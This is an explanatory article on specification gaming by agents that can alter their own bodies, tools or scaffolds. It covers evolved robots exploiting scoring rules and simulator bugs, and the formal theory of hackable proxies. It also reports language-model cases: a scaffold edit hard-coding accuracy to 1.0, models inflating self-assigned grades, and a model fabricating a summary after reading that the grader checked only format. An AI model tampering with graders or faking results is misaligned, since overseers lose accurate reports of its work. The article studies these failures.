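# Specification gaming when agents choose their own tools, bodies or scaffolding

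## What does it mean to game a specification by changing one's own design?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated measure of success while failing the purpose the measure stood for. No algorithm can optimise "drive well" or "fix this program" directly, so designers pick a number that a computer can calculate, such as distance travelled or tests passed, and use a search or learning process to increase it. This number is the *proxy score*, and the *intended objective* is what the designers hoped it would stand for. The *grader* turns behaviour into the score, and is often a short program but sometimes another AI model or a person watching video clips.

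Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around sixty examples in *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it.

Training in that experiment never changed the arm itself, only its *policy*, the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it perceives. An agent's *design* is everything else about it that somebody could change, including its body, its tools and the software that runs it. Engineers used to settle the design by hand before optimisation began, but they increasingly leave it open to change. Evolutionary searches now shape robot bodies together with their controllers, language-model agents write their own tools, and some coding agents rewrite the program that runs them. Such an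 agent, or the search that produces it, can raise the proxy score by changing the agent's design, and some of these changes do nothing to achieve the intended objective.

### CoastRunners, or gaming with a fixed design

The standard example of specification gaming by an agent with a fixed design comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a 2016 OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Human players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a finished race.

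The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the race, it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players.

The proxy score here was the game's points, and the grader was the game's own scoring code. The design was the boat and its controls, which training could not change, so the agent could gain points only by steering. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, points out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon. The behaviour also depended on the boat. If its turning circle had been too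 wide, the agent could not have kept hitting the targets in the lagoon, and the same scoring rule might have seemed like a good one.

### The two search problems

Write $d$ for a design, $\pi$ for a policy, and $P(d, \pi)$ for the proxy score that the two earn together. With the design fixed at $d_0$, as in CoastRunners, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \; P(d_0, \pi).$$

*Design freedom* is the range $D$ of designs from which the agent or the search may choose. With it, the problem becomes

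$$\max_{d \in D,\; \pi} \; P(d, \pi).$$

Now let $V(d, \pi)$ be how well the same pair serves the intended objective. In either problem, gaming means a high $P$ with a low $V$. But $V$ appears in neither formula, and nothing in the search responds to it except so far as $P$ happens to track it. (A proxy is formally "unhackable", in the sense of Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, if raising its expected value can never lower the true one.)

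The most direct comparison of the two problems comes from robotics. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) compares them on a simulated robot that must bring its working tip to a target. In one condition, the optimiser adjusts only the control parameters of a baseline body. In the other, it adjusts both body and control against the same objective. The first condition is the traditional one. In *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, a survey of over a hundred studies, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that engineers typically design the body by hand and treat it as a fixed part of the environment. With design freedom, the body becomes part of what is optimised.

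In practice researchers usually nest one search inside the other. An outer loop proposes a body, an inner loop trains a controller for it, and the score which that controller reaches becomes the body's score:

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \in D} P(d, \pi_d), \qquad \pi_d = \arg\max_{\pi} P(d, \pi).$$

This would give the same answer as the joint problem if the inner loop always found the best controller. Training has a limited budget, so it often doesn't, and each body is scored with whatever controller training reached. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) follows this approach with simulated robots built from small blocks, some of which expand and contract. A neural network learns to drive each candidate, and its total reward over an episode is used as the body's fitness. The proxy score therefore both shapes the controller and determines which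 bodies survive, so a flaw in it can distort both.

The same notation applies to software. For a language-model agent, $d$ is the toolset or the surrounding code, and $\pi$ is how the model behaves inside it. All of the optimization can happen in the search over $d$, without any change to the model's weights.

### Body, tools and scaffold

The three kinds of design freedom differ in who makes the choice, when, and how long the choice lasts.

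An outer search usually chooses a robot's body before the task starts, and the robot cannot change it during the trial. If the robot scores well, the search carries its body plan forward into later candidates. In one variant, the agent designs its own body. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a two-stage version in which a design policy first takes a series of building actions that turn a starting shape into a finished body, and a control policy then drives that body through the task. Rewards from both stages go into one total. Even in this version, the agent finishes designing its body before the first step of the task.

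For a language-model agent, a tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search or a script that parses a file. An agent that can make its own tools writes these programs itself, typically in the middle of a task, when it discovers that it needs one. A throwaway script disappears with the session, but a script saved to a reusable skill library will be used in later tasks, with any shortcut the agent built into it.

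The *scaffold* is the code around a language model that handles its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Many papers call it a harness, including *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026). That paper describes the usual loop for scaffold editing, in which the system proposes changes to its own code, runs the changed versions on tasks, evaluates the results and keeps the version it selects. The resulting scaffold therefore depends both on the edits the agent writes between rounds of tasks and on which of them the selection step keeps. Later versions inherit earlier changes by design, which lets real improvements accumulate but can also let a bad edit persist beyond the round in which it scored well.

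### Where the flaw can lie

A proxy score can fail to reflect its purpose because of the scoring rule, the environment, or how results are measured and recorded. Krakovna and colleagues divide the challenges in nearly the same way: capturing the task in a reward, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and avoiding interference with the reward itself.

The scoring rule was at fault in CoastRunners, the Lego arm task, and the case of evolved creatures that earned points for speed by growing tall and falling over. The physics worked as the designers expected and the scores were calculated correctly, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to reward.

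In other cases the request was reasonable, but the environment had a flaw that the agent could exploit. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. Dharna and colleagues report a subtler case from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which learning agents were supposed to win small battles. Their rewards went up because they had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary logic. Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a flawed reward if the fix had been to penalise the handover, and they concede that the distinction between flawed environments and flawed rewards is fuzzy. The location of the fix is a usable test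 of which kind of flaw it was, but it doesn't settle cases that could be fixed in either place.

Designers most easily take measuring and recording for granted. They usually assume that nothing the agent does can affect the task specification. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. It separates the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. The observed reward can be corrupted in two ways, by altering the function that computes it or by altering the information that goes into that function.

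An agent with a fixed design can sometimes do this. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable enough player could set its own score with the ordinary buttons. In a grasping experiment that Krakovna and colleagues retell, a robot used an ordinary hand and ordinary movements to hover between the camera and the object, which made the human grader believe it was holding the object.

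Scaffold editing makes such access much less exotic. The code open to editing may include the code that runs the tests, saves the results or picks the surviving version. Wang, Zhang and Shao illustrate this with a large and mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 before the program saves it to disk. In the notation above, one can split the proxy score into the behaviour $b(d, \pi)$ and the grader $G$ that scores it:

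$$P(d, \pi) = G\big(b(d, \pi)\big).$$

A new body changes $b$ but usually doesn't change $G$. A scaffold edit can change $G$ too, which makes the score $G_d(b(d, \pi))$. The score may then rise without any improvement in behaviour. Whether an agent can do this depends on which files it can edit in the loop.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the simplest case of an agent that controls its own grade. They argue that if some action always yields the maximum reward, and honest work always yields less in expectation, then the policy that maximises reward takes that action every time, however much it discounts the future. In the experiment, two small language models answered a question and then graded their own answer, and in one condition the grade was the reward. With Llama-3.1-8B on a summarising task, reward in that condition rose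 to about 0.95 while measured accuracy was near 0.05. The same model's accuracy reached about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward.

Overconfidence accounts for more than half of that inflation. When the models graded themselves but the grade did not affect their reward, they still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when it did. The remaining gap is still large, though the study covers only two models and three simple tasks. The design was also fixed throughout. The researchers gave each model control over its own grading, whereas an agent that edits its scaffold may be able to take that control itself.

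### Intent, and a muddle of words

An agent can game a specification without meaning to. An evolutionary search over bodies, for example, has no beliefs about what anyone wanted. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to camp on the early levels of the dungeon game NetHack and kill monsters for points, and write that the agents did not know this was undesirable. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define gaming without reference to motive, as an action that scores highly and that developers or users did not intend.

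Some of their own cases still look purposeful. In one test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to complete a set of small tasks, including summarizing an article whose file turned out to be empty. The model read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a shift across the field from simple early systems that found exploits more or less by accident to many cases in 2026 that look deliberate. Whether an exploit is deliberate matters a good deal for predicting what an agent will do next, but it doesn't determine whether the exploit is gaming. With design changes, there is a practical reason to keep the two questions separate, because someone who inspects an edited scaffold can compare the code before and after but has no comparable record of why the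 model wrote it. Wang, Zhang and Shao therefore classify edits by observable differences and leave intent out.

Researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" inconsistently. Dharna and colleagues treat them as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does the same, but then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena that the term describes. In the first, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function was wrong. In the second, a model cheats on a task it is given in a prompt, which can happen even if no faulty reward taught it to cheat.

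"Wireheading" is used even less consistently. The word goes back to experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement process and count it as a subset of reward hacking. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes four things that people call wireheading, including ordinary specification gaming, and reserves the word for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering to exclude merely gaming a reward function, while Wang, Zhang and Shao extend "tampering" to cover how a self-improving system runs, selects and passes on its versions.

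Specification gaming here means scoring well on a proxy without achieving the purpose behind it, whether during training or afterwards. It is also called reward hacking. This broad definition is useful for agents that can change their own design, because the same agent may exploit a loose scoring rule in one round and edit the results file in the next. Tampering means changing how results are produced, measured, recorded or selected instead of improving at the task. Tampering that raises the score is a form of specification gaming. An edit that corrupts the records without changing the score is still tampering, and the agent's next version may inherit it.

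## Why would more design freedom allow more ways to cheat?

We can compare a fixed design with a free one by treating the choice of design as the agent's first action. In *Transform2Act*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots this way, with the agent first building a body and then controlling it. The agent could add or remove joints and adjust bone lengths, sizes and motor strengths. Building earned no reward, so the agent learned which bodies to build only from how fast they later moved. Yuan and colleagues did not let the agent rebuild its body once it was moving, because adding or removing joints mid-run breaks the laws of physics and the agent might exploit that.

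When an agent can choose its design, its policy has to include that choice. A *full policy* $\sigma = (d, \pi)$ picks a design $d$ and then acts by the rule $\pi$. With the design fixed at $d_0$, the agent chooses from $\Pi_0$, the set of full policies that begin with $d_0$. With design freedom, it chooses from $\Pi_D$, the set of full policies that begin with any design in $D$. If $D$ includes $d_0$, then $\Pi_0$ is a subset of $\Pi_D$. The same description fits software, since writing a tool or editing a scaffold is an early action that changes what later actions can do.

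### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues ask when raising a proxy score could make the real outcome worse. They call a proxy $P$ and an intended objective $V$ *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, with

$$P(\sigma) < P(\sigma') \quad \text{and} \quad V(\sigma) > V(\sigma').$$

A search that moves from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ gains score but loses some of what the designers wanted. Ties don't count as hacking, so a proxy can give equal scores to options that differ in ways that matter and still be unhackable. Tampering is a special case of hacking.

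Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the one uncounted room can never outweigh a difference in the other two. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two clean rooms.

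If the robot in this example has a battery that lasts for only one room, the attic-only proxy becomes unhackable, because no available policy cleans two rooms. The reversal returns with a battery that lasts for two rooms, even though the scoring rule hasn't changed.

If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are in $\Pi$, and $\Pi$ is a subset of $\Pi'$, then both are also in $\Pi'$, so a pair that is hackable on $\Pi$ is hackable on $\Pi'$. Adding designs can therefore create reversals but can never remove one. The argument assumes that the old design stays available and that every old policy keeps its old values of $P$ and $V$, so it no longer applies if engineers install a better grader along with the new freedom.

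Conversely, shrinking the set of policies can make a proxy safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves this for an extreme case, where its proxy is unhackable on a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable already

Skalse and colleagues also prove a much stronger result about *stochastic* policies, which may choose actions at random. On the set of all such policies, a proxy and an intended objective are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) A useful but imperfect proxy therefore always ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the intended objective.

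The reason is that reward is linear in how often things happen. Let $F^{\sigma}(s, a)$ be the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value under a reward function $R$ is then

$$J(\sigma) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\sigma}(s,a).$$

Each policy is thus a point in a space with one axis for every pair of state and action, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Let $p$ be the proxy's direction and $r$ the intended one, keeping only the parts along which visit counts can change. If the angle $\theta$ between them is not zero, take a small step along $v = p/|p| - r/|r|$. Then

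$$p \cdot v = |p|(1 - \cos\theta) > 0, \qquad r \cdot v = -|r|(1 - \cos\theta) < 0,$$

so the proxy goes up and the intended objective goes down. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space, which leaves room to take such a step.

The theorem still applies if we consider only the competent policies that a good learning algorithm might settle on. Skalse and colleagues show that it covers both policies that come close to the best proxy score and policies that act almost deterministically, because each set still fills a solid region.

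A finite set of policies is different because its points have gaps between them. Starting from the true reward, one can turn its direction gradually until two policies tie, and stop before any pair changes places. The resulting proxy differs from the true reward but never reverses its preference between two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy exists for finite sets, including the set of all deterministic policies in a finite world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they missed: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A set of only two policies therefore fails. If the intended objective prefers one of them, any proxy that doesn't score them equally must either keep that preference or reverse it.

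The finite result guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, which doesn't help if the designer wrote down a different one. A safe proxy may also have very little room to differ from the true reward. In a world with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues count four deterministic policies and twelve orderings of them that some reward function can produce. In each ordering, only one pair of policies can be made to tie without making the whole reward constant.

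This complicates the claim that design freedom allows more cheating. An agent with a fixed body and stochastic policies already has a hackable proxy in almost every case, so more freedom cannot make things worse if we measure only whether the proxy can be hacked. If more freedom does harm, it must do so by making reversals, in which the proxy rises while the true reward falls, more rewarding for the agent, easier to find or more damaging.

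### A toy example: the falling pole

Some made-up numbers show how an exploit can go from worthless to winning. Suppose the proxy score is a robot's average speed over ten seconds, measured at its centre of mass, and the intended objective is a robot that can travel. An honest walker covers ten metres and scores 1 metre per second. Its rival is a rigid, uniform pole of height $L$, standing upright on a foot that stays put. The pole falls over. Its centre of mass starts above the foot and ends up $L/2$ metres to one side, so its score is

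$$\frac{L/2}{10} = \frac{L}{20} \ \text{metres per second}.$$

A pole taller than 20 metres beats the walker, even though its base never moves. A 20-metre pole that starts one degree off vertical takes about six seconds to fall, and poles up to about 50 metres land before time runs out.

With a height limit of 3.5 metres, the pole scores at most 0.175, far less than walking. A body of any height can use the exploit, but a walker 1.8 metres tall would score only about 0.09 by toppling over, much less than it would by walking. Toppling becomes the best strategy when the agent is free to choose a much taller body.

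The limit does not fully remove the exploit, since a 3.5-metre pole still beats any walker slower than 0.175 metres per second. This matters when an outer search scores each body with a partly trained controller, because early on, a body whose controller must learn to walk may score lower than one that only has to fall.

Researchers do set limits of this kind. In the benchmarks of *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026), where a search designs bodies along with their controllers, an episode ends if the robot's root segment rises above a height of 2.0 or tilts past a limit of 20 to 90 degrees, depending on the task. Another option is to penalize height. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the design as a leader and the controller as a follower that responds to it, which allows some reward terms to apply only to the design stage. A height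 penalty could be one of those terms, leaving the reward for walking unchanged.

### More tools, more to check

A tool usually has less dramatic effects than a 20-metre body, but each one brings new ways for work to go wrong, and somebody has to check for them. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the list of things to check grows faster than the list of tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, namely whether the agent used it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one was a suitable input for the other. With $T$ tools, the number of aspects is at least

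$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair does, five tools bring 15 aspects of quality and twenty tools bring 210. A team that writes two checks per tool would cover 10 of the 15 but only 40 of the 210.

In Wang and Huang's model, an agent has limited effort and puts too little of it into whatever the evaluation leaves out. As the number of tools $T$ grows, the share that the evaluation covers falls towards zero unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as $T^2$. Wang and Huang doubt that anyone will fund that, because the cost of connecting each new tool stays about the same while the cost of checking it against all the others keeps rising.

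Wang and Huang describe their axioms as undeniable, but their result depends heavily on $\alpha$ staying constant. If each new tool interacts with only three or four others, however many tools there are, the number of aspects grows in proportion to $T$ and an ordinary budget can keep up. They acknowledge that the count depends on how an analyst divides up "quality". They propose a good test, giving the same model larger and larger toolsets and measuring the aspects that its evaluation ignores, but leave it to future work.

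### Picking the winner from many candidates

The winning design in a search can score too high even when the scoring is right on average. Suppose a search scores $N$ equally good designs, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The design with the highest score is then the one with the most favorable error. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected size of that error. On average, the winner's score is too high by about $1.5s$ when $N$ is 10, $2.5s$ when it is 100, $3.2s$ when it is 1,000 and $4.9s$ when it is a million.

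James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It doesn't require normal errors or equally good options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate $\tilde v$, and $i'$ the option with the highest true value $v$. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'},$$

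because the winner's estimate is at least as high as that of $i'$, while its true value is no higher. If each estimate is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's overrating cannot average less than zero.

Real differences between the options make the curse milder. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overrating is $0.54s$, compared with $0.85s$ when all three are equal. The first figure comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Their original paper printed 0.22, which overstated how much real differences help. The curse is also milder when the options share the same error. If a simulator makes every robot two percent too fast, the ranking stays the same and no design gains an advantage.

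Design freedom acts on this effect mostly through the errors. $N$ counts only the designs that the search scores, so 1,000 trials give the same $N$ in a narrow space as in a vast one. But designs from a wide space have less in common, so their errors are less correlated. The errors may also be larger for unusual designs. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better aircraft wings, scores the wings with a predictive model. The model's errors vary most for wings unlike those in its data, and optimisation pushes the search towards such wings. The search also favours designs whose failures the model cannot detect. Suppose a search scores 1,000 familiar designs with a typical error of $s$ and 100 unusual ones with a typical error of $3s$, and all are equally good. The luckiest familiar design is overrated by about $3.2s$ and the luckiest unusual one by about $7.5s$, so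 an unusual design will usually win.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items that the loop never used for selection. When the loop selected on 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

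Noise let some harmful rewrites through without any tampering by these models. After the first round, most of their rewrites were harmful, and only 4 to 39 percent improved on the version they would replace. Hu and Tang analyze an extreme case in which every proposal is equally harmful and the loop draws fresh test items each round. Every accepted change then looks like a gain while real performance gradually declines, and proposing more candidates per round makes it more likely that one is accepted.

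Retesting can expose errors that come from a small sample of test items, but not the falling pole, which gets the same undeserved score every time.

### How often a reversal does harm

A hackable proxy may still work well. The cleaning robot with the larger battery has a hackable proxy, but if it maximises its attic-only score, it will clean the attic and perhaps one more room, so the owner is never worse off than with the small battery. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition doesn't account for how likely a search is to find a given policy, and it includes reversals that hardly anyone would worry about, such as one involving an agent that could solve climate change but scores badly at washing dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the requirement that a proxy be unhackable as clearly too restrictive.

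A larger design space could make a particular exploit harder to find. If the exploit requires a rare combination of joints, a search with a fixed budget may never try it. The search is more likely to find exploits like the pole's, which work for many bodies and need no skill from the controller.

The definition also doesn't measure how large a reversal is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* partly addresses this for errors in a simulator. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between simulated and real transition probabilities, over all states and actions, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. If the planning horizon is shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ steps, no policy can beat another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator and lose to it by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality. For a horizon of 100 steps, ruling out reversals of more than one point out of a possible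 hundred requires a $\delta$ below 1 in 10,000. Since $\delta$ is a worst case, and new bodies bring new states, adding designs can raise it but never lower it. The result is an upper bound, so the actual reversal may be much smaller.

The superset argument supports design freedom too. The larger set still contains every honest policy in the smaller one, so the best achievable value of $V$ cannot fall. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) let an agent learn parts of its body along with its policy, and found that the learned body suited the task better and made the policy easier to learn. Yuan and colleagues let their agent adjust only the attributes of standard hand-designed robots, such as bone length, and it outscored the same robots with their original bodies. When they also let it choose the skeleton, it produced a giraffe-like runner whose long neck added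 forward momentum and helped it balance. A strict height limit might have ruled out that runner as well as the pole.

These gains are in proxy scores, so they don't by themselves show that the robots got better at what their designers wanted. A video of a robot running stably is fairly convincing evidence that it did, but a rewritten scaffold of several thousand lines is much harder to check. Finding out whether a search with more freedom produces more good designs or more exploits requires experiments that vary the freedom while keeping the agent and the task the same.

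## What happened when bodies and controllers were optimised together in simulation?

For more than thirty years, researchers have let search algorithms design bodies, mostly through simulated evolution. Each candidate has a genome, a data structure that encodes both a body and a controller. A program builds the creature from its genome and puts it in a physics simulator, where a scoring rule turns its movement into a proxy score called *fitness*. The algorithm keeps the genomes that score best, replaces the rest with altered copies of them, and repeats this for many generations.

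In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, created a system that became the basis for much later work. Its creatures are made of rectangular blocks connected by movable joints. Each creature's genome is a network in which each node describes one block, including its dimensions and the joint that attaches it to its parent block. A node can link back to itself, so a short genome can produce a long chain of blocks. Each node also contains a small circuit of sensors, mathematical units and outputs that drive the joint, so a mutation that adds a leg also adds a way to move it.

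A typical population had 300 creatures. Each spent about ten simulated seconds in its world, after which the top fifth survived and their offspring replaced the rest. Sims ran many separate evolutions of 50 to 100 generations, which produced paddlers, water snakes, and land creatures that hopped or crawled like inchworms.

### Tall bodies, and the rules meant to stop them

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes Sims's first attempts to evolve walking. Sims scored land creatures by their average ground speed, and they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, the same exploit as the falling pole. Some added a somersault to carry the motion further.

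Sims fixed this by letting gravity act before the trial began. The simulator ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at a stable minimum height, and only then started measuring its movement. Tall bodies were still allowed, but they could no longer score by falling from their starting height.

Creatures again used falling when Sims had pairs of them compete for a cube. As before, he let the bodies settle first, and he started each creature behind a slanted boundary that forced taller ones further back. Some still reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward. Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, which accompanies a film of the results, mentions "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

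Peter Krčah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that stood still. Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground.

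Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better. When Krčah watched them, he found that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot high into the air.

Rough arithmetic shows why the repair failed. A uniform pole of length $L$ has its centre of gravity at $L/2$, so it earned $L/2$ under the first rule by standing still. Under the second rule, standing still earned nothing, but turning upside down could earn up to about $L$, roughly twice the most that height could earn before.

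Creatures could have exploited the flaw without strange bodies. One that was 15 centimetres tall could have raised its foot by about 15 centimetres by ending upside down, twice the height reached by the creatures that really jumped. But freedom over the body made the trick easy, because a top-heavy pole needs only one kick, and made it score far higher. Sims had scored jumping by the greatest height of a creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, Krčah's somersaulters would have scored very little, since their heads were near the ground when their feet were in the air.

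### Bodies that exploited the simulator

Falling towers obey the laws of physics, but other creatures scored well because the simulator got the physics wrong. Sims's swimmers are an early example. A simulator advances time in small steps, and Sims first used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. Lehman and colleagues explain that this worked for typical motion, but errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

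A frictionless spring shows where the free energy comes from. If the spring oscillates at angular frequency $\omega$ and each step lasts $h$ seconds, the Euler method changes its energy $E$ from one step to the next by

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_n.$$

A real spring of this kind would keep its energy constant. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a simulated spring that oscillates once a second gains about 0.4 percent of its energy per step, and one that oscillates ten times a second gains about 39 percent. Sims's later simulator used a more accurate method, which estimated its error and adjusted the step size accordingly.

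Sims's jumpers found a different bug. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. Sims patched this too, and warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, re-implemented Sims's work on standard PCs and also pointed out deficiencies in the off-the-shelf physics engines of the time.

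These two bugs are weaker evidence about design freedom than the towers are, because a fixed body could also exploit them. It could twitch if it happened to have a small part that moved quickly, and it could launch itself if its corners met. Design freedom helped because the search could create bodies with these features.

Nick Cheney's soft robots are a much clearer case. Their bodies were made of small cells, and the simulator set the length of its time steps by the number of cells. It used shorter steps for robots with more cells, which were expected to be less stable, and longer steps for smaller robots to save computation. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and these pushes made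 the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor.

Here the size of the body changed the accuracy of the test. Let $b_h(d, \pi)$ be the behaviour that the simulator computes for design $d$ and policy $\pi$ with a time step of $h$. A fair comparison would use steps that are short enough for every candidate. In Cheney's simulator the step depended on the design, so the proxy score was

$$P(d, \pi) = G\big(b_{h(d)}(d, \pi)\big).$$

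The grader $G$ measured distance correctly throughout, but the distance came from errors in the simulated physics. A cell moving downward at speed $v$ can sink up to $vh$ into the ground in one time step of length $h$. If the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness $k$, the cell gains up to $\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2$ of energy with no physical source, so doubling $h$ can quadruple that energy.

A controller could not lengthen the time step, because movement does not change how many cells a body has. A fixed body with many cells therefore could not use this exploit, however well its controller learned. Cheney's team corrected the flaw by increasing the damping on ground contact, raising the minimum creature size and adjusting how the time step was calculated. The minimum size restricted the design, while the other two changes made the simulator harder to exploit.

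Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches that ran without an exploit, so the rate of exploits is unknown. The collection also includes many exploits by agents with no body to change, such as a program meant to brake landing aircraft gently that instead overflowed the simulator's force calculation. The stories of Sims, Krčah and Cheney include no matching run with a fixed body and the same flaw, so they cannot show that freedom to change the body made exploits more common.

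These accounts are good evidence that the exploits occurred, since the researchers involved supplied them, but they cover only exploits that somebody noticed. Krčah's somersaulters stood out because their scores were nearly ten times better. An exploit that raised scores by 10 percent might have been mistaken for slightly better jumping.

### Keeping the body within limits

Later researchers often placed tighter limits on how the body could change. Ha used the Ant, a standard simulated robot with four legs, and let a learning algorithm adjust 36 numbers that set the length and thickness of its leg parts. Each dimension could change by at most 75 percent. The number of legs, the motors and the density of the materials stayed the same.

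Over ten runs, the Ant's mean score rose from 3,139 with the original body to 5,267 with a learned one. The worst run with a learned body scored 4,427, well above the best run with the original body, at 3,447. A two-legged walker on nearly flat ground already did well with its original legs, and its mean score rose only from 345 to 354.

The limits constrained the final designs. In the Ant that Ha describes in detail, some leg parts grew to 174 percent of their original length, just short of the maximum, and some shrank to about a quarter of their original thickness, the minimum. Ha notes that the method may produce unrealistic designs without the limit, and the project's website includes bloopers from unconstrained runs.

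Some of the gain inside the limits may be unrealistic too. Cutting a leg's radius to a quarter cuts its weight per centimetre to a sixteenth, but Ha's Ant kept motors of the same strength. Sims had tied the maximum strength of each joint to the cross-section of the parts it connected, which made thin limbs weak. Ha suggests that designers could add the strength of materials to the simulation. Without it, a thin leg never snaps, and a limit of 75 percent only restricts how much the search can gain from that.

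*Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) allowed far more variety. Its design space held about $10^{18}$ bodies with fewer than ten limbs, all symmetrical from left to right. On flat ground, some of the evolved agents moved by falling forward, using a single limb on the head to break each fall and push themselves on. On ground with hills, steps and rubble, agents had two symmetrical limbs for this purpose, which made them more stable.

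A creature that repeatedly falls and recovers does travel, so its gait differs from the cheat that Sims had to stop. The gait still shows that an environment can select against unstable bodies without any rule about their shape. Agents that evolved on rough ground were also shorter in height and longer from front to back.
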